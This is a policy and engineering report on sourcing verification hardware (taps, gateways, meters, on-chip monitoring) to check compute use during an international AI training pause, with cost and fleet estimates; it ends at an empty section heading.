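# Sourcing verification hardware for compute monitoring during a training pause

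## What a training pause would have to monitor, and with what equipment

A training pause stops frontier training, meaning runs large enough to produce AI models more capable than the best existing ones. States could agree to a pause by treaty, or a government could impose one on companies in its jurisdiction. In the usual version, people keep using existing models. To check a pause, an outsider needs equipment that shows what data centres are computing: seals, cameras, power meters, devices that copy network traffic, servers that rerun samples of past work, and monitoring circuits inside the chips. Engineers have designed most of this equipment on paper or tested parts of it, but nobody has made it in the quantity a pause would need.

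The prover is the party that owns the monitored data centre and must show that it complies. The verifier, often a rival state or an international body, checks the prover's claims. Their interests conflict because the prover fears that inspectors will steal its models, data and code, while the verifier must allow for a state determined to hide violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, accepts that any monitoring scheme must address both concerns.

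### Training and inference on the same machines

An AI model consists mainly of a large set of numbers called weights, and training is the process that sets them. The developer feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far its output falls from the target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, with the weights fixed. Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs.

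Training and inference share some of the same arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, a model that uses N weights needs about 2N operations to process one token (a word or piece of a word) in inference and about 6N in training. The 6N includes the same 2N forward calculation, plus roughly 4N to work out the changes to the weights, so about a third of the arithmetic in a training run is the same kind used in inference.

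Large training runs and inference differ clearly in how much their accelerators communicate. A large data centre has a frontend network, which carries requests, answers and files into and out of a group of servers, and a much faster backend network, over which accelerators exchange data while they compute together. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work on different batches and must combine their changes to the weights at every step, so heavy traffic crosses the backend for weeks or months. An answer to a user may come from a single accelerator or a few dozen, and the text that leaves through the frontend is tiny by comparison. A verifier could therefore treat a few hundred accelerators as one unit, called a pod, and monitor or limit the links between pods. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and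 found that five included limits on bandwidth or latency.

However, the difference in traffic is only a tendency. Operators spread the largest models over many accelerators even for inference, which puts traffic on the backend too. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Generating those answers is inference, and a power meter or a brief look at the traffic may not show that it is part of a training run.

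A full shutdown avoids the problem because the verifier needs only to confirm that the accelerators are off and stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the reliable fallback when other monitoring leaves doubt, partly because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. But a shutdown also stops the permitted work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI split its computing capacity roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that the inference half served around one billion users.

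The main argument for verification equipment is that it could let data centres operate during a pause. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen. The author claims no expertise, but Baker and colleagues also give reason to think a pause today would require closures, since they expect that states could circumvent chip-based and device-based monitoring until research makes substantial progress.

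### Counting chips and seeing what they do

According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to check that declared work is what the prover claims and complies with the rules, that known data centres run no undeclared work, and that nobody keeps a hidden data centre or a large scattered stock of chips. No single device can do all of this, so the verifier needs several classes of equipment.

| Equipment | What it observes | What it helps to establish |
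|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone opens, moves, adds or removes hardware | How many chips are present, and where |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Electricity use and other physical signals | Whether the chips are running, and roughly how hard |
| Network taps | Traffic on frontend or backend links | What data enter, leave or pass between accelerators |
| Memory probes | Contents of server or accelerator memory at chosen moments | Whether the model and data in memory match the declaration |
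| Recomputation servers | Results of rerunning a sample of declared work | Whether the work gives the recorded result |
| Monitoring built into chips or boards | Programs and data that the chip loads and processes | What each chip does, provided the verifier trusts the chip |

Inspectors would use seals and cameras to keep count of chips. A good seal is tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves visible traces even if the seal cannot prevent it. An inspector who finds the seal intact knows that the rack still holds the accelerators recorded at the last visit, but not whether they were used since then to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. To check how the chips were used, inspectors would use taps, probes, recomputation servers and built-in monitoring.

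Power meters are mainly useful for what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates from sensor readings how much computation a site performed and checks whether the work the prover declared adds up to that amount. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, a 5% error in the estimate could hide the output of 5,000 accelerators. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of AI compute as thousands of chips running for multiple months, so an error of that size matters. They also list predicting a workload's power draw as an unsolved research problem.

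Recomputation tests the prover's declarations by rerunning some of the declared work. As the work first runs, a network tap or the prover's own system records a hash of the inputs and outputs, a short digital fingerprint that commits the prover to the data without revealing them. The verifier later picks items at random, and the prover loads the declared model and inputs onto a small cluster that both sides have secured. The cluster reruns the work and compares the result with the record.

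Rerunning only a sample of the recorded items reduces the computation needed. If a fraction f of the items is false and the cluster reruns n of them, the chance of catching at least one false item is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of items false, 300 reruns give about a 95% chance. This assumes that every false item fails when rerun, which may not hold. Honest work does not always reproduce exactly, because accelerators can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. Baker and colleagues also warn that a prover might design code and data to pass a partial rerun. Recomputation cannot detect unrecorded work, so it must be combined with taps or meters.

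Many published plans rely on simpler means. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, four include monitoring devices outside the chip, and three include rerunning declared work. Inspectors and cameras can largely verify a shutdown, but they provide weak evidence about a running data centre.

Finding undeclared chips depends on sales records, satellites, informants and intelligence agencies, because none of this equipment can detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, but may miss smaller ones.

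### The installed fleet

Analysts measure the world's stock of accelerators in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's performance relative to an H100. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch AI counted more than 15 million, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use a higher Epoch total of 20.2 million, which they describe as "chips". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch total of 20 million H100-equivalents, which suggests that the 20.2 million figure also measures performance rather than the number of physical chips.

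Both totals are probably well out of date. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch's finding that the more than 60 very large AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026 represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, but this estimate is shaky because the 12 million includes unfinished sites.

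Growth rates give a rough cross-check. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a single year. If the 20.2 million figure describes the end of 2025, those rates imply 35 to 40 million by the end of July 2026. About 40 million is a reasonable planning figure, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

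The number of physical devices is harder to estimate, since a new accelerator may count as more than one H100-equivalent and an old one as less. As a rough illustration only, 40 million H100-equivalents would make up 160,000 pods if each equivalent were one chip and each pod held 250 chips.

Most of this hardware is in the United States. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Other figures for China differ because they measure ownership or access instead of location. The ownership data that Koopmanschap and Barten use attribute 1.12 million of the 20.2 million to China, under 6%, and leave out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk puts China's access at about an eighth of the world total, counting smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese users reach over the cloud.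 A verifier deciding where to install equipment needs the location figure. The access figure is a better guide to what Chinese developers could train, though some of the chips it counts may be in other countries.

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated, which should make installation easier to organise. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The prover may therefore be a cloud company that has to account for a tenant's work, which it may not be able to see in detail. And if the largest 60 or so sites hold only about a quarter of the total compute, equipment also has to reach many smaller sites.

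A pause that began tomorrow would apply to this fleet, so the first need is to retrofit monitoring equipment to data centres that are already built. Some AI chips already have useful security features, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved software. But Baker and colleagues see unsolved technical problems in using such features for verification and a risk that the supplier is untrustworthy, and they note that insecure chips may need to be replaced. Taps and sensors can go onto existing hardware, although the strongest taps would need redesigned components next to the chip.

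Rapid growth weakens the case for retrofits over a longer period. At 3.3-fold growth a year, about 70% of the capacity in place at the end of a year is less than a year old. If factories began to ship accelerators with trustworthy built-in monitoring, or chips that can run only inference, and production continued at that pace, the new hardware could make up most of the fleet within about a year of the first deliveries. But nobody has finished such a design, and a pause might itself restrict production. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, among other measures, halting any chip factory whose output inspectors cannot track. If production were restricted in this way, inspectors would still have to monitor the old fleet.

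### The political position in December 2026

As of 3 December 2026, no binding pause on frontier training appears to be in force, and no government appears to have announced a funded programme for verification hardware. The second point is less certain because small grants and classified work are rarely reported. The commitments on record are voluntary and concern slowing development or making it safer more than stopping it.

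The demand for verification tools came partly from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, judged this request broad enough to cover many policies. IFP's version of pacing would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encourage companies that crossed one to shift resources to inference, new applications or safety work. Equipment for monitoring such a rule would have to distinguish between kinds of research, which looks harder than distinguishing training from inference.

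In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety while export controls stay in place. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include audits and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

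Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on both counts. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible to allow time for an international deal, and he argues that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, a slowdown by one country would not last long enough, and the United States and China would each need a way to check the other's data centres. Amodei's programme depends much less on such checks, at least within the United States, where a regulator can send auditors.

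Anthropic has also delayed some of its own training, Lotz (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller internal research continued. A treaty with the same terms would be awkward to monitor, because accelerators would still be training models below the limit and the verifier would have to measure the size of each run. Anthropic's delay has no such monitoring that a foreign government could inspect.

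The White House accord of 29 September does not fill the gap, because none of the milestones CNA reports for it involves monitoring compute. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on independent audits and on protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems. The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

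The United States and China have a channel for discussing AI but no inspection arrangement on record. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which would take the talks well beyond incident reports.

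IFP also outlines a possible American verification programme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes, provide hardware for testing and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. The defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation would run research programmes, and philanthropists would fund prizes. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which would also cover its other duties.

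For now the field is small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya describes an early workshop on treaty verification, initiated by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, that drew about 40 people. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 meeting on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to the summary *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), although its programme covered much more than hardware. In August, Perrigo (2026) wrote in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* of "a small group of engineers" working on the technology. Amodo, a firm in the field, calls in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* for many more teams to build their own designs and for independent testers who also publish their negative results.

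## Design studies of equipment added to existing data centres

Much of the published design work on retrofits comes from Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a reference architecture, a general plan that engineers can adapt to particular sites. Cankaya published the draft partly so that specialists could point out mistakes.

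The plan requires equipment that fits AI hardware already in use, comes from existing supply chains, and takes weeks or months to deploy. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These ceilings are a guess about what politicians and companies would accept, and Cankaya adds that much higher costs would be sensible if they prevented a catastrophe. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an earlier study by Cankaya, set the outer limit at 5% and the ideal at 1%.

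### The reference architecture

In this architecture, simple devices record all the traffic on a pod's frontend links, and more complex machines later check a small random sample of it. A single pod can hold a large model and keep the heavy backend traffic inside. The prover must have no other way to communicate with the pod, so the plan also needs guards, inspections and physical barriers.

Cankaya follows a single user request through the system:

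1. The request enters the pod over a frontend link, and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap copies everything that crosses, including file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap computes hashes of groups of network packets. It does this with fixed circuits and does not interpret the content.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter on the fibre sends the same light to the prover, who recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
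4. The prover keeps the plaintext, which is the original traffic in readable form, and writes a manifest that says which hashes belong to which piece of work.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. It sends this challenge into an isolated room at the prover's site, over a link that carries data in one direction only.
6. The prover supplies the matching plaintext and the settings needed to repeat the work. Three small clusters in the room each check the plaintext against the hashes and rerun the computation.
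7. Each cluster checks whether the work complied with the rules, for example whether it was inference on a permitted model.
8. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides, and if the work was compliant it need contain only the hashes that the verifier chose.

A tap could send correct hashes and still hide a message in their timing or in subtle changes to the light. The prover therefore receives the signal on its own equipment and resends it on a new schedule, which removes any such message. A second splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the prover forwarded the hashes unchanged. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could also carry a message. Each side instead records when it receives each hash.

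The plan uses three clusters because neither side can prove to the other that a complex chip is free of hidden functions. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The clusters need different suppliers, hardware and software, since a shared flaw could defeat all three.

Each cluster can still use ordinary accelerators for the heavy computation. A small, simple computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the answer that the prover recorded, then compares the accelerator's result with that answer. A compromised accelerator could not copy the recorded answer because it would never receive it.

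If the plaintext is missing or does not match its hash, the prover fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work or recorded a wrong setting, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree, no result leaves the room and both sides investigate. A deliberate fault could leak one bit of information to the verifier, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on how many faults either side will tolerate.

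To enforce a training pause, the verifier also has to show that the declared inference accounts for the time the accelerators were working. Verified requests rule out training in a pod only if they used all its capacity. If they used half, the verifier would need power readings or memory checks to find out whether the pod used the rest for something else. The pods' isolation also helps, because accelerators in different pods could not exchange training data over the backend network.

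Cankaya treats memory checks as an optional addition. A probe requests randomly chosen pieces of data from a machine and times the reply, since data held elsewhere usually takes longer to arrive. The verifier can also fill a pod's memory with random data to erase its contents, which would take tens of minutes for the main memory and hours for the drives. A coarse version of the checks might need only small changes to the taps, but a finer one could need a probe in every server, which would mean 12,500 probes at a site with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server.

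The amount of recomputation needed does not depend on the size of the site. If 3,000 random reruns all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the records are false. But the same percentage allows more cheating in a larger fleet. If each record represents the same amount of work, 0.1% is the work of 100 accelerators at a site of 100,000, and of 10,000 in a fleet of 10 million.

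Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated room. They show cryptographically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya starts from a published result in which one accelerator took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could rule out a share of false computations above 0.028% with 95% confidence. Cankaya keeps this method as a fallback because frontier models are much larger and current proofs do not exactly reproduce accelerators' rounding.

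### What the Secure Gateway Device adds

A tap that only copies and hashes traffic leaves the prover some freedom in how it formats and times that traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) presents a design for a Secure Gateway Device that removes most of this freedom. The device sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world, and all traffic has to pass through it.

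The gateway first rewrites parts of each packet's header, the section that tells the network where to send the packet. Some header fields can hold almost any number, so a sender could use them to hide a message. The gateway replaces these numbers with random ones and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right user. It then holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information. It also hashes each packet's contents and sends the hashes to the verifier.

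If either side chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so Cankaya and colleagues use a digital coin flip. The prover's device and the verifier's device each commit to a number before seeing the other's, then reveal both, and the gateway combines them. The devices prepare these numbers in advance to avoid delaying traffic. Both sides watch the gateway's output through splitters to check that it used the agreed numbers.

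The paper also identifies a weakness in hashing very short messages. Many AI services send an answer one token at a time, and a model has only around 200,000 possible tokens. A verifier who knew the message format could hash every possible message in advance and use the results to identify each token from its hash. The paper recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message or using a hash that covers many packets. Either change would also reduce the storage needed.

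The gateway cannot close every gap. When a verifier reruns a model's answer, small rounding differences can make more than one answer acceptable, which leaves room for hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this gap is orders of magnitude larger than the others that remain, and that closing it depends on exact reruns. Because the gateway acts on communication, it could make the results of hidden work hard to extract without stopping the work itself.

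### Questions that need a working system

The estimates depend heavily on the traffic on a data centre's frontend links, and Cankaya had no measurements of this from a large AI site. The tap study starts from the text sent to users and allows for 100 times as much traffic. This allowance may be generous, but only an operator's records or a trial could confirm that. A trial would also show how much of the outgoing traffic a verifier can explain from the incoming traffic. Some of it, such as routine messages about temperature or hardware faults, is hard to reproduce.

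A design on paper also cannot establish how often the equipment would raise false alarms. A hash check might fail because of cheating, a software bug or a stray change to one bit of memory. If false alarms are common, honest states could be accused of cheating, and a state that did cheat could blame a malfunction. Cankaya wants an agreed procedure for investigating failures and tests to identify their usual causes.

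Resistance to attack is equally uncertain. A hostile government could build a copy of the system and practise attacks on it in private before trying one at a monitored site. Cankaya proposes adding enough independent checks that the risk of being caught outweighs the gain. A red team would have to test whether the checks are really independent. Nobody has yet built the header-rewriting function in fixed FPGA circuits. Cankaya and colleagues had only a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second, compared with 100 gigabits a second for a typical link at the edge of a data centre.

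The main studies also share an author and many assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence. An independent team might choose different pod sizes, links or safeguards and reach a very different parts count.

### The parts

Both designs use mostly ordinary network components. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. This makes it suitable for small production runs and makes it harder for a saboteur at the factory to predict what the chip will do. A transceiver converts between electrical signals and light. An optical splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

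| Part | Purpose | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters | Give both sides a copy of the same signal | Tapped links and links that carry hashes, challenges or results |
| Transceivers | Send and receive light | Tapped links and hashing devices |
| FPGAs | Hash traffic and rewrite packet headers | Tapped links, traffic and number of suppliers |
| One-way links | Carry challenges into the isolated room | Number of rooms |
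| Storage drives | Keep the prover's plaintext and both sides' hashes | Traffic and how long the parties keep records |
| Radio and acoustic sensors | Detect communication that avoids the taps | Number of enclosed pods |
| Recomputation clusters | Rerun sampled work | Three per room |
| Power meters | Show how hard the accelerators are working | Whether they measure sites, pods or chips |

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight server racks, with radio jammers, radio and sound sensors, filters on the power cables, and breaks in the cooling pipes. These barriers are meant to limit hidden communication to a few kilobits a second, because blocking it completely would cost far more.

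The study estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each eight-rack group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the racks. This estimate assumes mass production and is based on only three weeks of research. The power filters account for much of the uncertainty, since manufacturers now build the high-security versions mostly by hand. The estimate also leaves out the cost of guards and of any servers that inspectors might destroy by taking them apart.

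### Where to put power meters

Power meters help account for unused compute capacity that data from network taps cannot explain. Baker and colleagues list designing or selecting suitable sensors as an open task, along with tamper-proof server enclosures.

The number of meters depends on where they are installed. A verifier could quickly put a few on the main electricity supply with little access to the servers, but their readings would include cooling, storage and other equipment and would not show which accelerators were busy. A sensor on every accelerator would show whether a supposedly idle chip was running, but a site with 100,000 accelerators would need 100,000 sensors, and installers would have to open the servers to fit them.

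More sensors would not necessarily make the total more accurate. If the verifier's model underestimates the power that honest inference uses by 5%, the same error could apply to every chip, and the total would still be wrong by 5%. Finer measurements help more when the errors differ from chip to chip, or when the verifier mainly wants to find machines that should be off. One meter per pod may be a reasonable compromise, since the taps also monitor individual pods and a site this size would need only about 390 meters.

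### A worked count for 100,000 accelerators

The following example estimates how many frontend taps a large site would need, assuming that every pod has the same number of links and that the verifier monitors every link.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at the site | 100,000 | Assumption |
| Accelerators per pod | 256 | Assumption, equal to 32 servers with eight accelerators each |
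| Pods | 391 | 100,000 ÷ 256, rounded up |
| Tapped links per pod | 8 | Assumption |
| Tap points | About 3,130 | 391 × 8 |
| Hashing devices per tap point | 3 | Assumption, with one device from each of three suppliers |
| Hashing devices | About 9,400 | 3,130 × 3 |
| Installed cost per accelerator | $40,000 | Assumption |
| Total hardware cost | $4 billion | 100,000 × $40,000 |
| Budget per tap point at the 1% ceiling | About $12,800 | $40 million ÷ 3,130 |
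| Budget per tap point at the 10% ceiling | About $128,000 | $400 million ÷ 3,130 |

The assumed hardware cost is plausible. Cankaya cites an Epoch AI estimate of $9.3 billion for a site with 200,000 accelerators, or $46,500 per accelerator, including land and utilities. Cankaya attributes a third of such costs to buildings and other facilities, which leaves about $31,000 per accelerator for hardware. The 1% budget would be about $9,900 per tap point using the $31,000 figure and $14,900 using the $46,500 figure.

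A fleet of 10 million accelerators would need 100 times as much equipment, with about 313,000 tap points and 940,000 hashing devices across 39,000 pods. That would be a large order for a part that Cankaya guesses is made in the low millions each year. The weakest assumption is the number of tapped links per pod. With two per pod, the fleet would need about 235,000 hashing devices.

Cankaya's own estimate for frontend taps is far lower, at about 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers for 200,000 accelerators, with a total cost of $885,000. Halving that for 100,000 accelerators would give 75 FPGAs and about $440,000, or roughly 0.01% of the hardware cost.

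The difference comes from where the taps go. Cankaya's estimate sizes the equipment for the total traffic at the edge of the data centre. The worked example puts separate devices on every link to every pod, though each link carries very little. Cankaya estimates that a 256-accelerator pod serving text sends less than one gigabit a second, while a single mid-range FPGA can hash about 400 gigabits a second. An operator could therefore merge a pod's eight links before the tap and reduce the site's 9,400 hashing devices to about 1,170. Taps at the edge would need even less equipment, but they would miss traffic between pods inside the building, which is a serious loss for a training pause.

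Cankaya assumes that an FPGA costs $5,000 and a transceiver costs $450. If each hashing device needed one FPGA and two transceivers, the parts for 9,400 devices would cost about $55 million, or 1.4% of the cost of the site's hardware. That is above the ideal ceiling even before installation costs. With merged links, the parts would cost about $7 million.

### Storage

The Secure Gateway Device paper gives a method for estimating storage. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each of 100,000 accelerators produces 2,000 tokens a second all year, and that the service wraps every token in a separate 200-byte message:

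100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year.

The paper also assumes a 32-byte hash for every message, which adds about 200 petabytes (200,000 terabytes) of hashes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storing a year of plaintext takes 45,000 drives and costs about €22.5 million. By the same method, the hashes need about 7,000 more drives, costing about €3.6 million for each side that keeps a full copy. For 10 million accelerators, the plaintext alone would fill 4.5 million drives and cost €2.25 billion.

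This estimate is intended as an upper limit for text services. Most of each message is packaging, so sending ten tokens together would shrink the plaintext by roughly a factor of eight. Storing one hash for every 100 messages would reduce the hashes from 200 petabytes to two. But the price covers only the drives, not servers, electricity or backup copies.

The storage estimate is also much more sensitive to unexpected traffic than the tap estimate. If frontend traffic were 100 times higher than expected, taps would still be cheap, but the drives needed to store all the extra traffic for a year would cost €2.25 billion at this one site, more than half of what the hardware cost. The prover could avoid some of this expense by deleting data that it can reproduce exactly, or by agreeing to a shorter storage period. It is therefore worth measuring real frontend traffic before anyone orders drives.

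### The cost of the whole retrofit

The 1% ceiling applies to the whole system, so the taps cannot use all of it. The room with three recomputation clusters could be as small as three racks, according to Cankaya. MIRI assumes $4 million per rack for current Nvidia equipment, so three racks would cost $12 million. MIRI's barriers would add $6 million to $26 million if their cost depends on the number of accelerators.

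With 9,400 hashing devices and the upper estimate for plaintext storage, the parts would cost roughly $96 million to $116 million, or 2.4% to 2.9% of the hardware cost, counting a euro as a dollar. With merged links and ten-token messages, the total falls to about $28 million to $48 million, or 0.7% to 1.2%. Both versions are well below the 10% ceiling, but meeting the 1% target depends on design choices that nobody has tested. These totals exclude installation, guards, spare parts, power meters and memory probes.

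The ceilings would be harder to meet at small sites, because each site needs an isolated room. At a site with 5,000 accelerators worth $200 million, a $12 million room alone would equal 6% of the hardware's value. Several sites could share a room, but the provers would then have to send confidential data out of their buildings.

### Why backend taps cost more

Cankaya estimates that the backend links between one 256-accelerator pod and the others can carry about 205 terabits a second, more than 200,000 times the pod's expected frontend traffic. Recording all the backend traffic would require an impractical amount of storage. The links are also sensitive to delay, so a device that holds and rewrites traffic, as the Secure Gateway Device does, would slow the accelerators.

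Cankaya proposes putting splitters on every backend link and using an optical switch to connect one link at a time to an FPGA. The prover cannot predict which link will be connected next. This would sample about 0.01% of the traffic and cost around $25,000 per pod, or 0.2% of the pod's price. Taps deeper in the network could cost up to 1.5%. Taps on the links to storage would add 0.3% to 0.5%, or about 0.6% to 0.75% if the operator also had to replace transceivers. At the example site, taps on the links between accelerators would cost between $8 million and $60 million, compared with about $440,000 for frontend taps at the edge.

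Even equipment that only samples traffic may be difficult to install. A splitter takes light away from the working link, and some links have little light to spare. Many short links use a type of fibre that does not suit splitters, so operators would have to replace the transceivers on those links. The captured data are also mostly intermediate numbers, which mean little until the prover identifies the calculation that produced them.

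These costs would be easiest to avoid under a pause that allowed only inference, since operators could keep each pod separate and monitor its frontend links. If the agreement still allowed smaller training runs, Cankaya expects the verifier to need either backend taps or a monitored boundary around the whole training cluster. Backend taps would also miss some traffic, because the newest systems connect dozens of accelerators within a rack by copper cable, which optical splitters cannot tap. To copy that traffic, network chip makers would have to change their designs, which Cankaya expects to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

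## Design studies of monitoring built into chips and boards

Makers of AI hardware could build monitoring into accelerators, where it could record programs and data that never cross a network link. They could change the firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip's control processors. They could add parts to the circuit board that holds the accelerator, its power supply and its connectors. Or they could change the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing.

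An informal 2026 estimate, based on conversations with semiconductor companies, gives a lead time for each kind of change. Its example is Nvidia, but by the same estimate other chip designers would probably need about as long, because they rely on the same manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan.

| Level | What it could record | Who makes the change | When in production | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
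| Firmware | Software loaded, activity counts, samples of weights, replies to location checks | The chip's designer, who must sign the code | At any time, including after sale | One to two months |
| Board | Power use, traffic through the board, some contents of memory | The board or server maker, usually with the chip designer's help | Before assembly of the board | A few months for an added microcontroller |
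| Die | Operations, instructions and data inside the chip | The chip's designer and the factory | Before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory | More than two years |

### What each level offers

A firmware update can reach accelerators already in data centres, but the chip's designer has to take part because secure boot blocks any code the designer has not signed. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that several other companies make components that sit beside the accelerator and could update those components' firmware themselves.

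Chips already collect much of the raw information that monitoring needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 counts its operations, instructions, memory accesses and link traffic. New firmware could sign these counts and send them to the verifier. It could also save samples of a model's weights at intervals and record their hashes, as the researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed, which would show whether the weights were changing.

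However, Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary. The verifier also has to trust the company that wrote the firmware, so Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have to trust an American company, and American inspectors would have the same problem with Chinese chips.

At board level, the simplest proposal adds a microcontroller (a small, cheap processor) that hashes each set of weights sent to the accelerator. The hashes could reveal training, because a chip in training would constantly produce new weights, while one serving customers might load a few thousand different sets. However, an accelerator keeps its weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in the same package as the die, so it can update them without sending anything across the board. The microcontroller would miss these updates unless it could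 read that memory directly.

Petrie and Aarne describe how a device in a server's expansion slot might read an accelerator's HBM. Nvidia already allows other companies' devices to do this, but its current security mode for confidential work blocks such reads, and a sophisticated prover might be able to falsify the replies. They also suggest replacing parts that operators can already swap, such as the network interface controller, which connects a server to the network. Amazon, for example, fits its own controllers in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. A monitoring version could come from a company other than the accelerator's maker and could go into servers already in use.

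Changes to the die give the best access and are the hardest to remove. The factory prints every chip from the same pattern, so nobody can divert some chips before the monitoring goes in. The circuits need not take up much space. One design that Ansari reviews has 10,000 small security blocks, each of which would stop part of the chip from working unless it received regular authorisation. Each block uses up to 40,000 transistors, so together they use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that blocks protected against physical attacks would need more.

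These lead times affect which generations of Nvidia chips could include each change. Nvidia is now selling its Rubin generation, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, and expects to release the next one, Feynman, in 2028. The informal estimate, made before Rubin went on sale, was that firmware changes could reach most Rubin chips, board changes might be ready for Feynman, and a change to the die could make Feynman only if Nvidia accepted it immediately. If work on the die began in December 2026, a lead time of more than two years would last until about 2029, so the first Feynman chips would probably ship without the change. Nvidia could still add it to later production runs.

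### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

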